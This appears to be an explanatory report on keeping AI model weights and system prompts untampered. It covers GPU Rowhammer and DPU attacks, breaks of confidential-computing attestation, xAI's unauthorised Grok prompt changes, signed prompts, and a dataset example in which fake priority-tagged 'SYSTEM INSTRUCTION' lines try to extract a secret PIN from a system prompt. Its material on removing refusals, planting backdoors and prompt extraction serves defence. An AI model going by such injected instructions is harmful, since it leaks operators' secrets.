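The table contains 387 double flips and 2 triple flips. These were recorded with error correction off, so they show what correction would have had to deal with, although some news reports present them as errors that got past it. The team could turn correction on only for the A6000, because it rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't allow the change. With correction on, four banks of the A6000 produced 94 errors that the memory detected but couldn't repair, and one that it repaired wrongly without any warning.

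Each detected error stops every program on the GPU and forces a reset. Hammering caused about one such error an hour. If a cloud server needs 18 minutes to recover, the attack makes it unavailable for almost a quarter of the day. It took 18 hours to reach the ninth such error in one bank, after which the card marked itself as defective and eligible for replacement.

A crash may come too late to stop an attacker from using the corrupted data. The GPU detects a double flip immediately but can take up to 10 milliseconds to stop the running programs, which can still read the bad value until then. If that value is in a page table, the attacker's program can use the altered entry to overwrite the record of its own privileges on the host. This takes less than a millisecond, and the program keeps its new privileges after the GPU crashes.

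This method takes about four days to prepare and then less than two minutes to carry out. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in suitable places. The method also requires the IOMMU to be off, because GPUBreach's way around it takes longer than the 10 milliseconds available. The single undetected error had no such time limit, so the team used it to take over the host with both error correction and the IOMMU on.

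Because the GPU responded late, the attacker could use 26 errors in addition to the undetected one. If the GPU stopped programs before they could read a corrupted value, double flips would cause only crashes.

With error correction on, an attacker trying to corrupt weights directly would also depend on these undetected errors. The team found one such error in four banks, and searching each bank took at least a day, so searching all 384 would take more than a year. Taking over the machine is quicker and gives the attacker access to every weight at once.

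### Which GPUs are vulnerable

The GPUThor paper demonstrates the takeover with error correction enabled on only one card, the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says it works on all four. The A5000 is probably vulnerable too, since it had far more double flips, but the team couldn't test it.

No data-centre GPU in either Toronto study produced a bit flip. GPUHammer failed on the A100, and GPUThor failed on the A10, A30, L4 and L40 when the team tried it on one gigabyte of each card's memory. Neither paper reports a test on the H100 or on data-centre Blackwell GPUs, which are more common in the machines that run large models today.

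These failures are only moderately reassuring. The A100 may have memory that is more resistant to flips, a better form of target row refresh, or built-in error correction that hides single flips, and Lin and colleagues couldn't tell which. The number of known flips on the A6000 rose from 8 to more than 57,000 within about a year, because researchers found a better way to hammer it.

The Next Web also reports a claim that the takeover could still work on the A100. The paper argues that it could if someone first produced a triple flip. An A100 can confine a detected error to the program that caused it, but its error correction is no stronger than the A6000's, so a triple flip could still get past it.

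### NVIDIA's response in August 2026

The Toronto team told NVIDIA about GPUThor in April 2026, and NVIDIA published a security notice on 21 August. According to a summary by OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for research, NVIDIA advises customers to turn on both error correction and the IOMMU, monitor memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares their GPUs. For work that needs more assurance, NVIDIA recommends its data-centre products. OSG adds that neither error correction nor a new driver is a complete defence by itself.

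According to The Next Web, there is no patch for existing cards, and the researchers say a fix requires new hardware. They have in mind hardware that would count how often a program activates each memory row and refresh the neighbouring rows before their bits flip, or use a stronger error-correcting code that can repair several wrong bits. They plan to publish the attack code on 15 November 2026.

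Monitoring the GPU's count of corrected errors adds almost no overhead and should catch a careless attacker, because hammering causes many single-bit flips, each of which the GPU corrects and counts. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Checking it the next morning would also be too late, because the final stage of the attack takes less than two minutes.

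### Targeted flips in language models

A pharmacy company might not notice a flip that changed one of its model's behaviours and left the rest alone, though it would soon notice if the model started answering every question with nonsense. The GPUThor paper cites two 2025 works on targeted changes. *PrisonBreak* is about removing a language model's refusals with at most 25 chosen flips, and *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* is about planting a backdoor in a neural network with one flip.

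Researchers who simulate such flips in software can change any bit in the model, but Rowhammer attacks on real memory can change only bits stored in weak cells, and usually only in one direction.

A language model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits and fills 14 gigabytes. At GPUHammer's rate of 16 flips per gigabyte, about 220 of those bits would be in weak cells. At GPUThor's rate on the A6000, about 1.6 million would be, or one bit in 70,000. Even at that rate, 25 bits chosen in advance have practically no chance of all being in weak cells. The attacker would have to move parts of the model around in memory until the chosen bits fell on weak cells, or search for a harmful combination among the bits that can flip. Error correction would repair nearly all of these single flips anyway.

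GPUHammer caused physical bit flips, whereas the earlier study it built on, *Terminal Brain Damage*, simulated them. The models it attacked were all image models, and ThaiCERT mentions language models only in connection with the theft of their weights.

A takeover removes most of this difficulty, because an attacker who can write anywhere in GPU memory can set the 25 bits directly, regardless of which cells are weak. A simulation that finds 25 damaging bits is then a fair guide to what the attacker could do to the model, provided they have a copy of the weights to search.

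### Separate GPUs, repeated checks and safer number formats

The simplest defence is not to share a GPU with other customers. Rowhammer works only if the attacker's data and the victim's are in the same memory bank. Some NVIDIA GPUs can be split into sections with separate memory, and Lin and colleagues say that either this or renting a whole GPU would have stopped their attack on the image models. However, a customer who needs a fifth of a GPU would have to pay for all of it to rent it whole, and The Next Web points out that many cloud companies make their money by selling shared GPU time.

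Giving a GPU to a single user doesn't protect it from software that user runs. The A6000 takeover with error correction on assumed a single-user GPU, on which an unprivileged program attacked the host. A company could introduce such a program by running a downloaded software package alongside its model.

Randomising where data goes in memory was a promising defence in 2025 because the attacker would have to search for weak cells again after every restart. On the A6000, that search took about 20 hours with GPUHammer but takes 20 seconds with GPUThor, so the defence is now much weaker.

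The company could also recheck the weights while the model runs. An A6000 can read its memory at up to 768 gigabytes per second, so reading a 14-gigabyte model takes about 18 milliseconds, plus the time for hashing. Checking once a minute would take little of the GPU's time, but the model could give wrong answers for up to a minute before the check finds a flipped bit.

A checksum built into the calculation can find a large error at once. Suppose a layer has two outputs, with weights 0.01 and 0.02 for the first and 0.03 and 0.04 for the second. The software stores the sum of the weights for each input, 0.04 and 0.06. If the inputs are 2 and 1, the outputs are 0.04 and 0.10, which add up to 0.14. The stored sums give the same total:

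*0.04 × 2 + 0.06 × 1 = 0.14*

If a flip turns 0.01 into 655, the outputs add up to about 1,310, and the software can stop before anyone sees the answer. For a layer with 4,096 outputs, the check adds about one multiplication for every 4,096 the layer already does. Because of rounding, the software must accept small differences, so it will miss flips in the low fraction bits, which have little effect on the outputs.

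Both checks cover only the weights. According to ThaiCERT, GPUBreach could also manipulate models through cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, and the weights might still be correct. An attacker who controls the whole machine could also switch off the checks or replace the stored sums. Rechecking is therefore useful against stray bit flips and attacks by another user of a shared GPU, but not once an attacker controls the machine.

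A different number format can limit the damage from each flip. With 8-bit integers, the software stores a whole number from −128 to 127 and multiplies it by a shared scale. If the scale is 0.001, it stores 0.01 as 10. Flipping the top bit changes 10 to −118, so the weight becomes −0.118. That is a large error for one weight, but far smaller than a change to 655. The format also halves the memory that 16-bit weights need, but introduces some rounding error. The scale is usually a floating-point number, and a flip there could corrupt every weight that uses it, so it needs separate protection.

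By contrast, bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, makes the problem worse. It has eight exponent bits, and flipping the top one from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 2¹²⁸, a 39-digit number. A company that keeps such a format could have its software reject any weight larger than the largest one in the original model. This check takes little computation and would catch the flips that ruined the image models, but 25 carefully chosen changes could stay within the normal range.

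## Changing weights through server hardware, and confidential computing

In October 2026, the security company Eclypsium showed that an attacker can change a model's weights in memory through the hardware that helps run a server. According to a CNN story carried by Scripps News, in one test an altered model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to the hospital. In another, the tampering greatly raised a model's estimate of the probability that China would invade Taiwan.

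The attack went through a data processing unit (DPU), a small computer that takes over networking and encryption from the server's main processor. A DPU can read and write the server's memory without involving the main processor, which is called direct memory access. This speeds up data transfers, but it also lets an intruder who controls the DPU overwrite weights. The intruder can write any value anywhere the DPU can reach, without needing a weak memory cell in the right place as a Rowhammer attacker does.

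To get that far, the intruder generally needs network access to the DPU or to a baseboard management controller, a small computer that administrators use to manage a server remotely. Certain security settings must also be off. The researchers say the attack then takes less than a minute and the user notices nothing.

NVIDIA, which made the platform used in the demonstration, replied that it had found nothing new to the industry and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agrees that these protections exist but says their effect "depends on how they are configured and used". The companies therefore disagree mainly about how alarming the result is, which depends on how many data centres leave the protections off. Neither company gave CNN a figure.

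Eclypsium sells a service that checks the hardware and firmware of AI servers, so it profits from concern about their security. However, two independent hardware specialists reviewed the findings at CNN's request and found them credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as any other attack through direct memory access. The story doesn't name a model or give a success rate, so it is weak evidence of how precisely an attacker could control a model's answers.

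### Verified start-up and limits on memory access

A server starts in stages, and verified start-up (or secure boot) makes each stage check the next. The first program is fixed in the chip at the factory and can't be replaced. It checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware, the low-level software that prepares the hardware. The firmware then checks the program that loads the operating system, which in turn checks the operating system. If a signature is wrong, start-up stops.

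Verified start-up stops an intruder from installing altered firmware, but only if every check works. *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit* describes how two Eclypsium researchers, Lyakhov and Michael, got around it on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU. They installed malicious code that runs before the DPU's operating system, then used the DPU to attack the memory of the server it was meant to protect. Outdated firmware, like an outdated model, keeps its valid signature, so the device also has to reject versions below a certain number. A server contains dozens of components, many with their own firmware, and the operator has to keep all of it up to date.

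The IOMMU limits the damage from a compromised device. It keeps a table of the memory each device may use and blocks every other request. For example, if the table gives a DPU only the 64 megabytes it needs for network data, an intruder on the DPU can corrupt that data but can't reach weights stored elsewhere.

The IOMMU may be off, as the Rowhammer attacks on page tables showed. Even when it is on, its table may permit too much access. Large AI clusters often let network hardware write directly into GPU memory to save time, and a table that allows this may also expose the weights.

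The machine's owner controls all these settings. A pharmacy company that rents a server can ask whether the IOMMU is on, but it has to trust the owner's answer. Confidential computing tries to solve this problem by having the hardware keep the owner's software out and report on its own state.

### How a protected server earns the decryption key

Suppose the pharmacy company wants to run its model on a rented NVIDIA H100 GPU without trusting the cloud company's software. The steps below draw on NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* and on *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), which reconstructs much of the GPU's largely undocumented design.

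1. The pharmacy company builds and signs an image, a file containing the operating system, the GPU driver and the software that will run the model. It encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a key server that it controls.
2. The cloud company starts the image as a protected virtual machine. The main processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the cloud company's software never sees, and hashes the image as it loads. Devices such as DPUs can't access this memory directly.
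3. The GPU goes through its own verified start-up, in which each stage checks NVIDIA's signature on the next. It then closes off its protected memory to the rest of the server.
4. The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU agree on secret keys and use them to encrypt the data they exchange.
5. The company's verifier, a program that checks evidence, sends a fresh random number called a nonce. The main processor and the GPU return signed reports containing the nonce and hashes of their firmware and settings. The processor's report also covers the image.
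6. The verifier checks the signatures, the nonce and the hashes. It compares the hashes with reference values, meaning those it expects from approved software.
7. If everything matches, the key server releases the key. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over the encrypted link.

The nonce prevents the cloud company from reusing an old report. Without it, the cloud company could save a valid report on Monday, change the firmware, and send the same report on Friday. Friday's nonce is different, so Monday's report fails the check. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the nonce match and the hash comparison as separate results, so a company checking the report can see which one failed.

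The GPU's signature depends on a secret fixed in the chip during manufacturing. Gu and colleagues explain that the GPU combines this secret with the hashes of certain firmware to make its signing key, so different firmware produces a different key. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from that key to NVIDIA's root certificate, and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them. NVIDIA also supplies the reference values for its GPU firmware and drivers. The pharmacy company therefore has to trust NVIDIA to make the GPU, sign its firmware and define which firmware and drivers count as correct.

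Gu and colleagues also tested how well the GPU blocks access by the server's owner, by scanning about 4.2 million positions in its control registers, which hold settings and status information. With protection on, only 1,042 returned a value other than zero or an error. NVIDIA doesn't document what most of these registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether leaving them readable is safe.

They found a more serious problem in the commands sent to the GPU. The link encrypts the contents of each command but leaves much of the surrounding information readable and open to change. A hostile server might use this to reorder, repeat or drop some commands, though it couldn't rewrite their contents. The researchers couldn't determine whether the main path for ordinary GPU programs was secure, because NVIDIA doesn't publish the source code for that software. They reported their findings to the company.

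According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 also doesn't encrypt its own memory or the fast NVLink connections between GPUs, while the next generation, the B100, encrypts both. The H100's memory sits in the same package as the GPU chip and is hard to reach without destroying something, which makes the lack of memory encryption less serious.

### What a match proves about the weights

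The GPU's report covers firmware, settings and driver versions, but not the model, so it would still match if the GPU were about to run a poisoned copy of the pharmacy company's weights.

The encryption key provides the connection to the weights. If the company uses a form of encryption that detects changes made without the key, and its approved software accepts only weights that decrypt properly, the cloud company can't substitute its own weights. The company could also put the hash of the weights in the image. The report would then identify one exact model, but the company would need a new image and new reference values each time it updated the weights.

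*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology for protected virtual machines, makes the general point that attestation shows what code was loaded but not whether it is correct. If the approved software had a bug that let users run commands, an intruder could change the weights from inside the virtual machine without breaking its encryption.

The protection also covers only what the image contains. Suppose the approved software reads its system prompt from the cloud company's storage. The owner could remove the line "never suggest a dose above the licensed maximum", and the next report would still match every reference value. To prevent this, the company has to include the prompt in the image or make the software check a signature on it. The same applies to steering vectors and other settings that affect the answers.

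### Running costs on current GPUs

Encryption and the extra checks slow the server down only slightly if the software is set up well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same work with and without protection on a server with eight B200 GPUs.

| Work | Loss of speed with protection |
|---|---|
| Answering, one GPU, adapted software | under 1% |
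| Answering, four GPUs, long answers | about 1.5% |
| Answering, eight GPUs, long answers | about 3% |
| Answering, one GPU, standard software | 34% to 39% |
| Training, eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

Most of the slowdown with standard software comes from waiting. Each instruction that the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. In one test, producing the next token for each user required about 185 instructions, which adds about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally takes 4.5. Bundling instructions removes most of this delay. The processor also has to wait for each new token to come back from the GPU, and NVIDIA's changes to the serving software largely remove that delay.

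Encrypting the traffic between GPUs also takes time, which better software can't eliminate. The loss also depends on the kind of question. On eight GPUs, it rose to about 14% when answers were only 256 tokens long. A pharmacist's question about a dose probably gets a short answer, so the pharmacy company should measure its own workload before relying on the 3% figure. If its model fits on one GPU, there is no traffic between GPUs to encrypt.

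Loading the weights is much slower. In different tests, data moved to a protected GPU at 3.5 to 10 gigabytes per second, compared with about 52 without protection. A 131-gigabyte model would therefore take 13 to 37 seconds to load instead of less than 3, which matters little for a server that runs for weeks.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they may have a commercial interest in low figures. They do report the bad results alongside the good ones and describe each setup in detail. But they tested only one server, and they didn't measure how long it takes to perform attestation or start the protected virtual machine.

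### Attacks on the memory connection

All these guarantees depend on secrets inside the processor, and researchers have found cheap ways to extract some of them. Three attacks announced in September and October 2025 use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its slot. Everything the processor writes to that module passes through the board encrypted.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current server processors use deterministic encryption, which turns the same data at the same memory address into the same encrypted value every time. If a memory location can hold only "yes" or "no", an attacker who learns the encrypted form of each can read every later value there without the key. An earlier version of Intel's technology for personal computers avoided this weakness by varying the encryption with every write, but it protected at most 512 megabytes. Intel gave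 up the varying encryption to support up to a terabyte on servers.

WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, exploited this weakness on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the attack required physical access and less than $1,000 of second-hand equipment. The researchers extracted a key that Intel's SGX technology uses to sign attestation reports. With that key, an attacker can run the code without protection while posing as genuine protected hardware.

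*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to DDR5, the type of memory in current servers. The team again spent less than $1,000 on equipment, compared with earlier researchers' estimate of about $170,000, and needed only tweezers and simple soldering irons. The attacker also has to control the server's operating system, which a dishonest owner already does. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) quotes a report that the attack takes three minutes.

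Intel's signing key leaked because of how the processor calculates a signature. For each signature, it picks a secret number *k*, processes a few bits of it at a time and uses each group of bits to look up an entry in a small table. Suppose each group has four bits, so the table has 16 entries. An attacker who knows the encrypted form of all 16 can see which one the processor uses, and learns four bits of *k*. For a 256-bit *k*, 64 lookups reveal the whole number. The signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*, which satisfy

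*s k = z + r d*

in a form of arithmetic where results wrap around at a known limit. Here *z* comes from the hash of the signed message and *d* is the permanent signing key. Once the attacker knows *k*, only *d* is unknown, so a single signature is enough to calculate it.

With a key from a fully updated machine, Chuang and colleagues could sign false reports for both SGX and TDX, Intel's technology for protected virtual machines. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running the work without any protection, by presenting a genuine GPU report from another computer as their own. A fresh nonce doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can forward it to the other computer and get a fresh report back. One of the two applications they broke this way was an interface for a language model. (Atlas, the system that records training runs, also relies on TDX, so a forged report could vouch for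 a run that never took place in protected hardware.)

On AMD's newest server processors, the team read signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. AMD's feature for hiding encrypted memory from the server owner's software didn't prevent this, because it doesn't hide the signals between the processor and memory.

Battering RAM can change data as well as read it. Its interposer behaves normally while the server starts, then redirects the processor's requests to other memory locations. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham, says the interposer costs less than 50 euros and leaves no trace. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack can corrupt encrypted memory or replay it, which means putting old contents back. For example, if the pharmacy company lowered a maximum dose from 40 to 20 milligrams, an attacker could restore the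 encrypted "40" without decrypting it. The attack worked on Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes BadFuse, an attack that doesn't need physical access. AMD gives each processor a different signing key for each firmware version, so that a machine with old, flawed firmware can't sign reports as if it had the latest version. But AMD calculates all of these keys from one secret seed. BadFuse runs code on outdated firmware and extracts the seed, which lets the attacker calculate the key for the latest version and sign reports with it. The paper demonstrates the attack on EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP.

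| Attack | Access needed | Technology affected | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Physical | Intel SGX (DDR4) | A key that signs reports |
| Battering RAM | Physical, briefly | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP (DDR4) | The ability to redirect, corrupt or replay protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP (DDR5) | Forged Intel reports, and keys read from an AMD virtual machine |
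| BadFuse | Software only | AMD SEV-SNP (EPYC Milan) | The seed for the keys that sign reports |

WireTap and TEE.fail only read memory, but they still threaten a model's integrity. An attacker who can forge a report can get the pharmacy company's key server to release the key to the weights. The attacker can then decrypt the weights, change them and run the altered model, while the company sees a report that looks valid.

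### The chipmakers' reply

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel said the same about WireTap and Battering RAM, and later confirmed that its position hadn't changed after TEE.fail. Intel does recommend a memory integrity feature in its newer processors that gives more protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a software update can't change the encryption itself, so servers already in use will keep this weakness.

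The chipmakers had stated these limits before the attacks appeared, but the way people describe confidential computing doesn't fit them well. Asad and Grunseid, for instance, name "someone with physical access" among the people it keeps out. *AMD SEV-SNP* describes the arrangement more accurately. The same company usually owns the hardware and runs the software beneath the virtual machine. The customer has to trust the company as the owner of the hardware, even though they distrust it as the operator of that software.

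This makes sense for some customers. Suppose the pharmacy company is mainly worried about a cloud administrator who works remotely, or an intruder who has taken over a DPU. Neither can put a circuit board into the server, so confidential computing should stop both from changing the weights, even if the IOMMU settings are wrong. BadFuse is an exception because it needs only software, so the company should refuse reports from EPYC Milan processors unless it knows that AMD has fixed the problem.

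The reply is less convincing if the attacker is a maintenance technician, who may have a few minutes alone with a server. KU Leuven's researchers mention data centre staff as possible attackers. Cameras, locked racks and a rule that two people must be present would make an attack harder. But these are the cloud company's own measures, and an attestation report doesn't show whether the company enforces them.

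Confidential computing can't give a company the protection it needs if it distrusts the data centre's owner. The owner controls the building, the staff and the operating system, and the equipment for a physical attack costs less than $1,000. The technology still makes cheating harder, because somebody has to open a server and may have to involve colleagues who could talk. That may deter a large cloud company with a reputation to lose, but perhaps not an unknown one or one acting on a government's orders.

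Forged reports are also a problem for customers who chose a trustworthy data centre. An attacker can buy one server, extract its key at home and sign reports that appear to come from a properly protected machine. The customer therefore needs to know where the machine is as well as what kind it is. Intel suggests that owners identify the certificates of the machines they control, and Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers accept only particular processors known to be in secure places. *TEE Anchor* proposes that the organisation operating a machine vouch for it. These measures keep out impostors, but they rely on the owner's word, so they don't help a customer who distrusts the owner.

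The pharmacy company could buy its own servers, or it could check the rented one against a copy of the model on a computer in its office, comparing their answers to a random sample of the pharmacists' questions. If the owner's tampering affected 1% of answers, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one affected answer (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The company would have to compare the recommended doses instead of the exact wording, since rounding on different GPUs can change a sentence. This check would almost certainly miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

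### How outsiders can check Apple's servers

Reference values are useful only if someone knows which software they represent. The pharmacy company knows because it built its own image. People who use someone else's AI service usually don't know, and Apple designed Private Cloud Compute with this problem in mind. Apple introduced the service in 2024 to answer requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac alone.

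Apple promised to publish every version of the software that runs on these servers, and to record each version's hashes in a public transparency log. Before sending a request, the user's device checks a signed report from the server, and it sends the request only if the server's software is in the log. Apple can't secretly send one user's requests to a server running altered software unless it can also make that server misreport what it is running.

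In October 2024, Apple released tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac download the published software, compare it with the log and run it in a virtual machine. It also published the source code of some security components and offered up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. Outsiders can look for a hidden function that changes answers, but most of the software comes as compiled programs, which are much harder to read than source code. They may also find such a function late, because Apple can take up to 90 days to publish a version after adding it to the log.

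Unlike AMD and Intel, Apple takes responsibility for defending against physical attacks. It says it photographs the servers' components in high resolution during manufacturing, seals each server with a switch that detects tampering, and checks the servers again when they reach the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process. Requests also pass through a relay, run by another company, that hides the user's network address, so someone who broke into one server would struggle to direct a particular person's requests to it.

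Apple makes the chips, writes the software, runs the servers and issues the certificates that identify them. A user can't tell from the log whether Apple has built hardware that misreports the software it runs. But changing the software for everyone would leave a public record that any researcher could examine. The pharmacists who use a model on an ordinary rented server would have no such record.

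## The unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt

On 14 May 2025, someone changed the standing instructions of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on his social network, X. The change did not affect the model's weights or the servers' hardware, but users noticed it the same day. People who asked Grok about unrelated subjects, such as why companies find it hard to replace their software, got replies about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat describes the replies as coherent, and some cited statistics on farm murders.

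xAI posted a statement the next day. It put the change at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, and called it an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It also said that someone had "circumvented" the company's existing review process for prompt changes. It didn't publish the added text, name the person or explain how they got around the review. Grok's own posts blamed a "rogue employee", but that isn't evidence, because a chatbot may simply repeat what people around it are writing.

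There are several ordinary ways to skip a review. An engineer may be able to edit the live configuration directly, approve his own change, or use a route meant for emergencies. In all three cases, the server accepts whatever text reaches it, so the review protects only one of the routes. (A learning rate typed straight into a launch command escapes review in the same way.)

xAI promised three things:

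- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review.
- A team would watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems had missed.

### The incidents of February and July 2025

Three months earlier, users had found an instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee who thought the change would help had pushed it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). xAI reversed the change once users had reported it (The Decoder, 2025).

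A stricter login wouldn't have prevented the change, because the person who made it was a real employee and xAI's systems evidently let one employee change the prompt alone. Requiring a second person's approval might have prevented it, if that person had objected.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". In one of two accounts of the cause, Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) points to an update from the preceding weekend, which told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that instruction on the Tuesday.

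The company later gave a different explanation. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that, according to xAI, an update to other code at about 11 pm on 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions. KION, a Californian television station, quotes some of them. One began "You tell it like it is" and described Grok as not afraid to offend the politically correct. Another told Grok to understand the tone of a post and reflect it in the reply, so a hateful post could produce a hateful answer.

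In both accounts, the company's own update was at fault, and no intruder or unauthorised employee was involved. Authentication would have accepted the update because it came from xAI.

| Incident | Who made the change | Would a stricter login have stopped it? | Would a compulsory second approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | One employee, acting alone | No | Yes, if the second person had objected |
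| May | Not disclosed | Unknown | Yes, if the server had refused unapproved text |
| July | xAI, through its own update | No | Only if the approver had seen the final prompt and foreseen the effect |

### Whether xAI kept its promises

xAI did publish its prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found prompts in the repository for Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and a feature that explains posts, along with text that xAI adds to requests from outside developers. In mid-July, the company also published a correction there. Grok 4 had been searching the web when people asked for its surname, and had picked up a joke about "MechaHitler". When people asked for its opinion, it had looked up what Musk thought. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) considered the most relevant change to be a new line telling the model to base its answers on independent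 analysis.

But the published prompts weren't always the ones in use. Willison noticed that the "tell it like it is" sentence blamed for the July posts was never in the repository's history. He said xAI was updating the repository by hand and recommended that the company automatically publish each new prompt when it goes live.

The updates then seem to have stopped. On 23 September 2026, xAI's GitHub page showed that the prompt repository was last updated on 18 November 2025, although other repositories on the page had been updated in September 2026. xAI probably changed its prompts during those ten months without updating the public copy, since it had changed them at least three times in July 2025 alone. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, had warned in May 2025 that publication might turn out to be "transparency theater" that ended once it embarrassed Musk. The gap only partly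 supports her warning, because the reason for it isn't known.

Outsiders can't check whether xAI made the review compulsory. The July failure suggests that any new checks didn't cover all the code that adds text to the prompt.

The evidence also suggests that xAI's monitoring was poor. The July update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot on X, a long time for a team that is supposed to watch it day and night. In November, Grok praised Musk during parts of a couple of days, claiming among other things that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, before xAI began deleting the posts, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*. OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026) records another investigation in March 2026. If a monitoring team existed throughout,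 it reacted slowly or lacked the authority to turn the bot off.

Most of xAI's competitors publish less of their system prompts. The Future of Life Institute found no published system prompts for the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its website and mobile apps and keeps a record of changes, but the institute notes that the published text has omitted descriptions of the model's tools. In 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI laboratory that publishes its chat systems' prompts, so he apparently no longer counted xAI.

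### A system prompt that needs two signatures

A server can refuse any prompt that didn't go through review, which would close the gap that xAI described in May. The pharmacy company from the earlier examples could do it like this:

1. An engineer proposes the complete new text, labelled with the name of the service and a version number, such as "pharmacy chat, version 42".
2. Two other people read the change and look at the results of the dose tests run with it. Each then signs a hash of the name, version and text together, using a separate key.
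3. The publishing software adds the hash, the version and the names of both signers to a transparency log.
4. Before using the prompt, the server recalculates the hash and checks that the two signatures belong to different people on its list of approvers. It also checks the name of the service, looks for the entry in the log, and rejects any version older than the last one it used.
5. If a check fails, the server keeps the last valid prompt and alerts somebody.

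Suppose an employee wants to remove the line "never suggest a dose above the licensed maximum". If he deletes it from the stored text, the hash changes and both signatures fail. If he restores version 17, which two people signed before the line was added, the server rejects it as too old. If he copies over the signed prompt of an internal test bot that has no dose limit, the server rejects it because it carries the wrong service name.

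Signing a prompt is much easier than signing weights. A few thousand words take far less than a millisecond to hash, so the server can repeat the check for every conversation. The log also prevents the published prompt from going out of date, because if the server uses only prompts in the log and the company publishes the log, the published text is the text in use. Outsiders still have to take the company's word that the server performs the check, unless the hardware attests to the server's software.

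Emergencies need a separate rule because finding two approvers at 3 am may take an hour, and a harmful prompt would stay live in the meantime. The company can let any engineer on duty turn the service off or switch to a plain fallback prompt that two people signed in advance, without letting that engineer write new instructions.

Anyone who can replace the server's checking code can skip the check, so that code needs the same protection as the prompt. Two careful reviewers can also approve a bad prompt, because they can't predict everything the model will do with it. An instruction like "You tell it like it is" looks harmless, so the tests in step 2 matter as much as the signatures.

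The July incident shows another weakness. If other software adds text after the server has checked the signature, the model receives a prompt that nobody has approved. The server should therefore check the signature last, when the prompt is complete. Some parts of the prompt, such as today's date or the name of the hospital, vary between conversations, so the approvers can sign a text with marked gaps and limit what may go into each one.

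### Why the model never sees the signature

These measures determine who may change the stored prompt, but they don't ensure that the model follows that prompt rather than other text that looks like it.

Chat software gives each message a role. *System* is for the operator's standing instructions, *user* for the person's questions and *assistant* for the model's earlier replies. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) notes that some providers add a *developer* role, which ranks between system and user. The software joins all the messages into one sequence of tokens, with special tokens marking where each message begins and its role. The model reads this sequence and predicts what comes next.

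The server checks the signature before this point and passes on only the text. Putting the signature into the sequence wouldn't help, because a language model can't reliably do the arithmetic needed to verify it, and nothing would force the model to act on the result.

A server can at least prevent users from forging the markers. When a user types the characters that make up a marker, the server can encode them as ordinary text instead of the special token. If it produces the special token, the user's next sentence appears to come from the operator.

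Reliable markers show where each message came from, but how the model uses that information depends on its training. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a dataset for training models to respect the order of roles, includes an attack that needs no forged marker. The system message contains a secret four-digit PIN. The attacker writes that any line beginning "SYSTEM INSTRUCTION" counts as a system instruction with the priority number given beside it. The attacker then adds a line with priority 1,000 demanding a full copy of the original system message, including the PIN, and a line with priority 1,001 instructing the model to explain why this breaks no rule.

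A program that compares role labels would treat these only as words in the wrong message, but a language model has to infer that they carry no authority, and it can get this wrong.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) writes the usual order as

*system ≻ user ≻ history ≻ tool*

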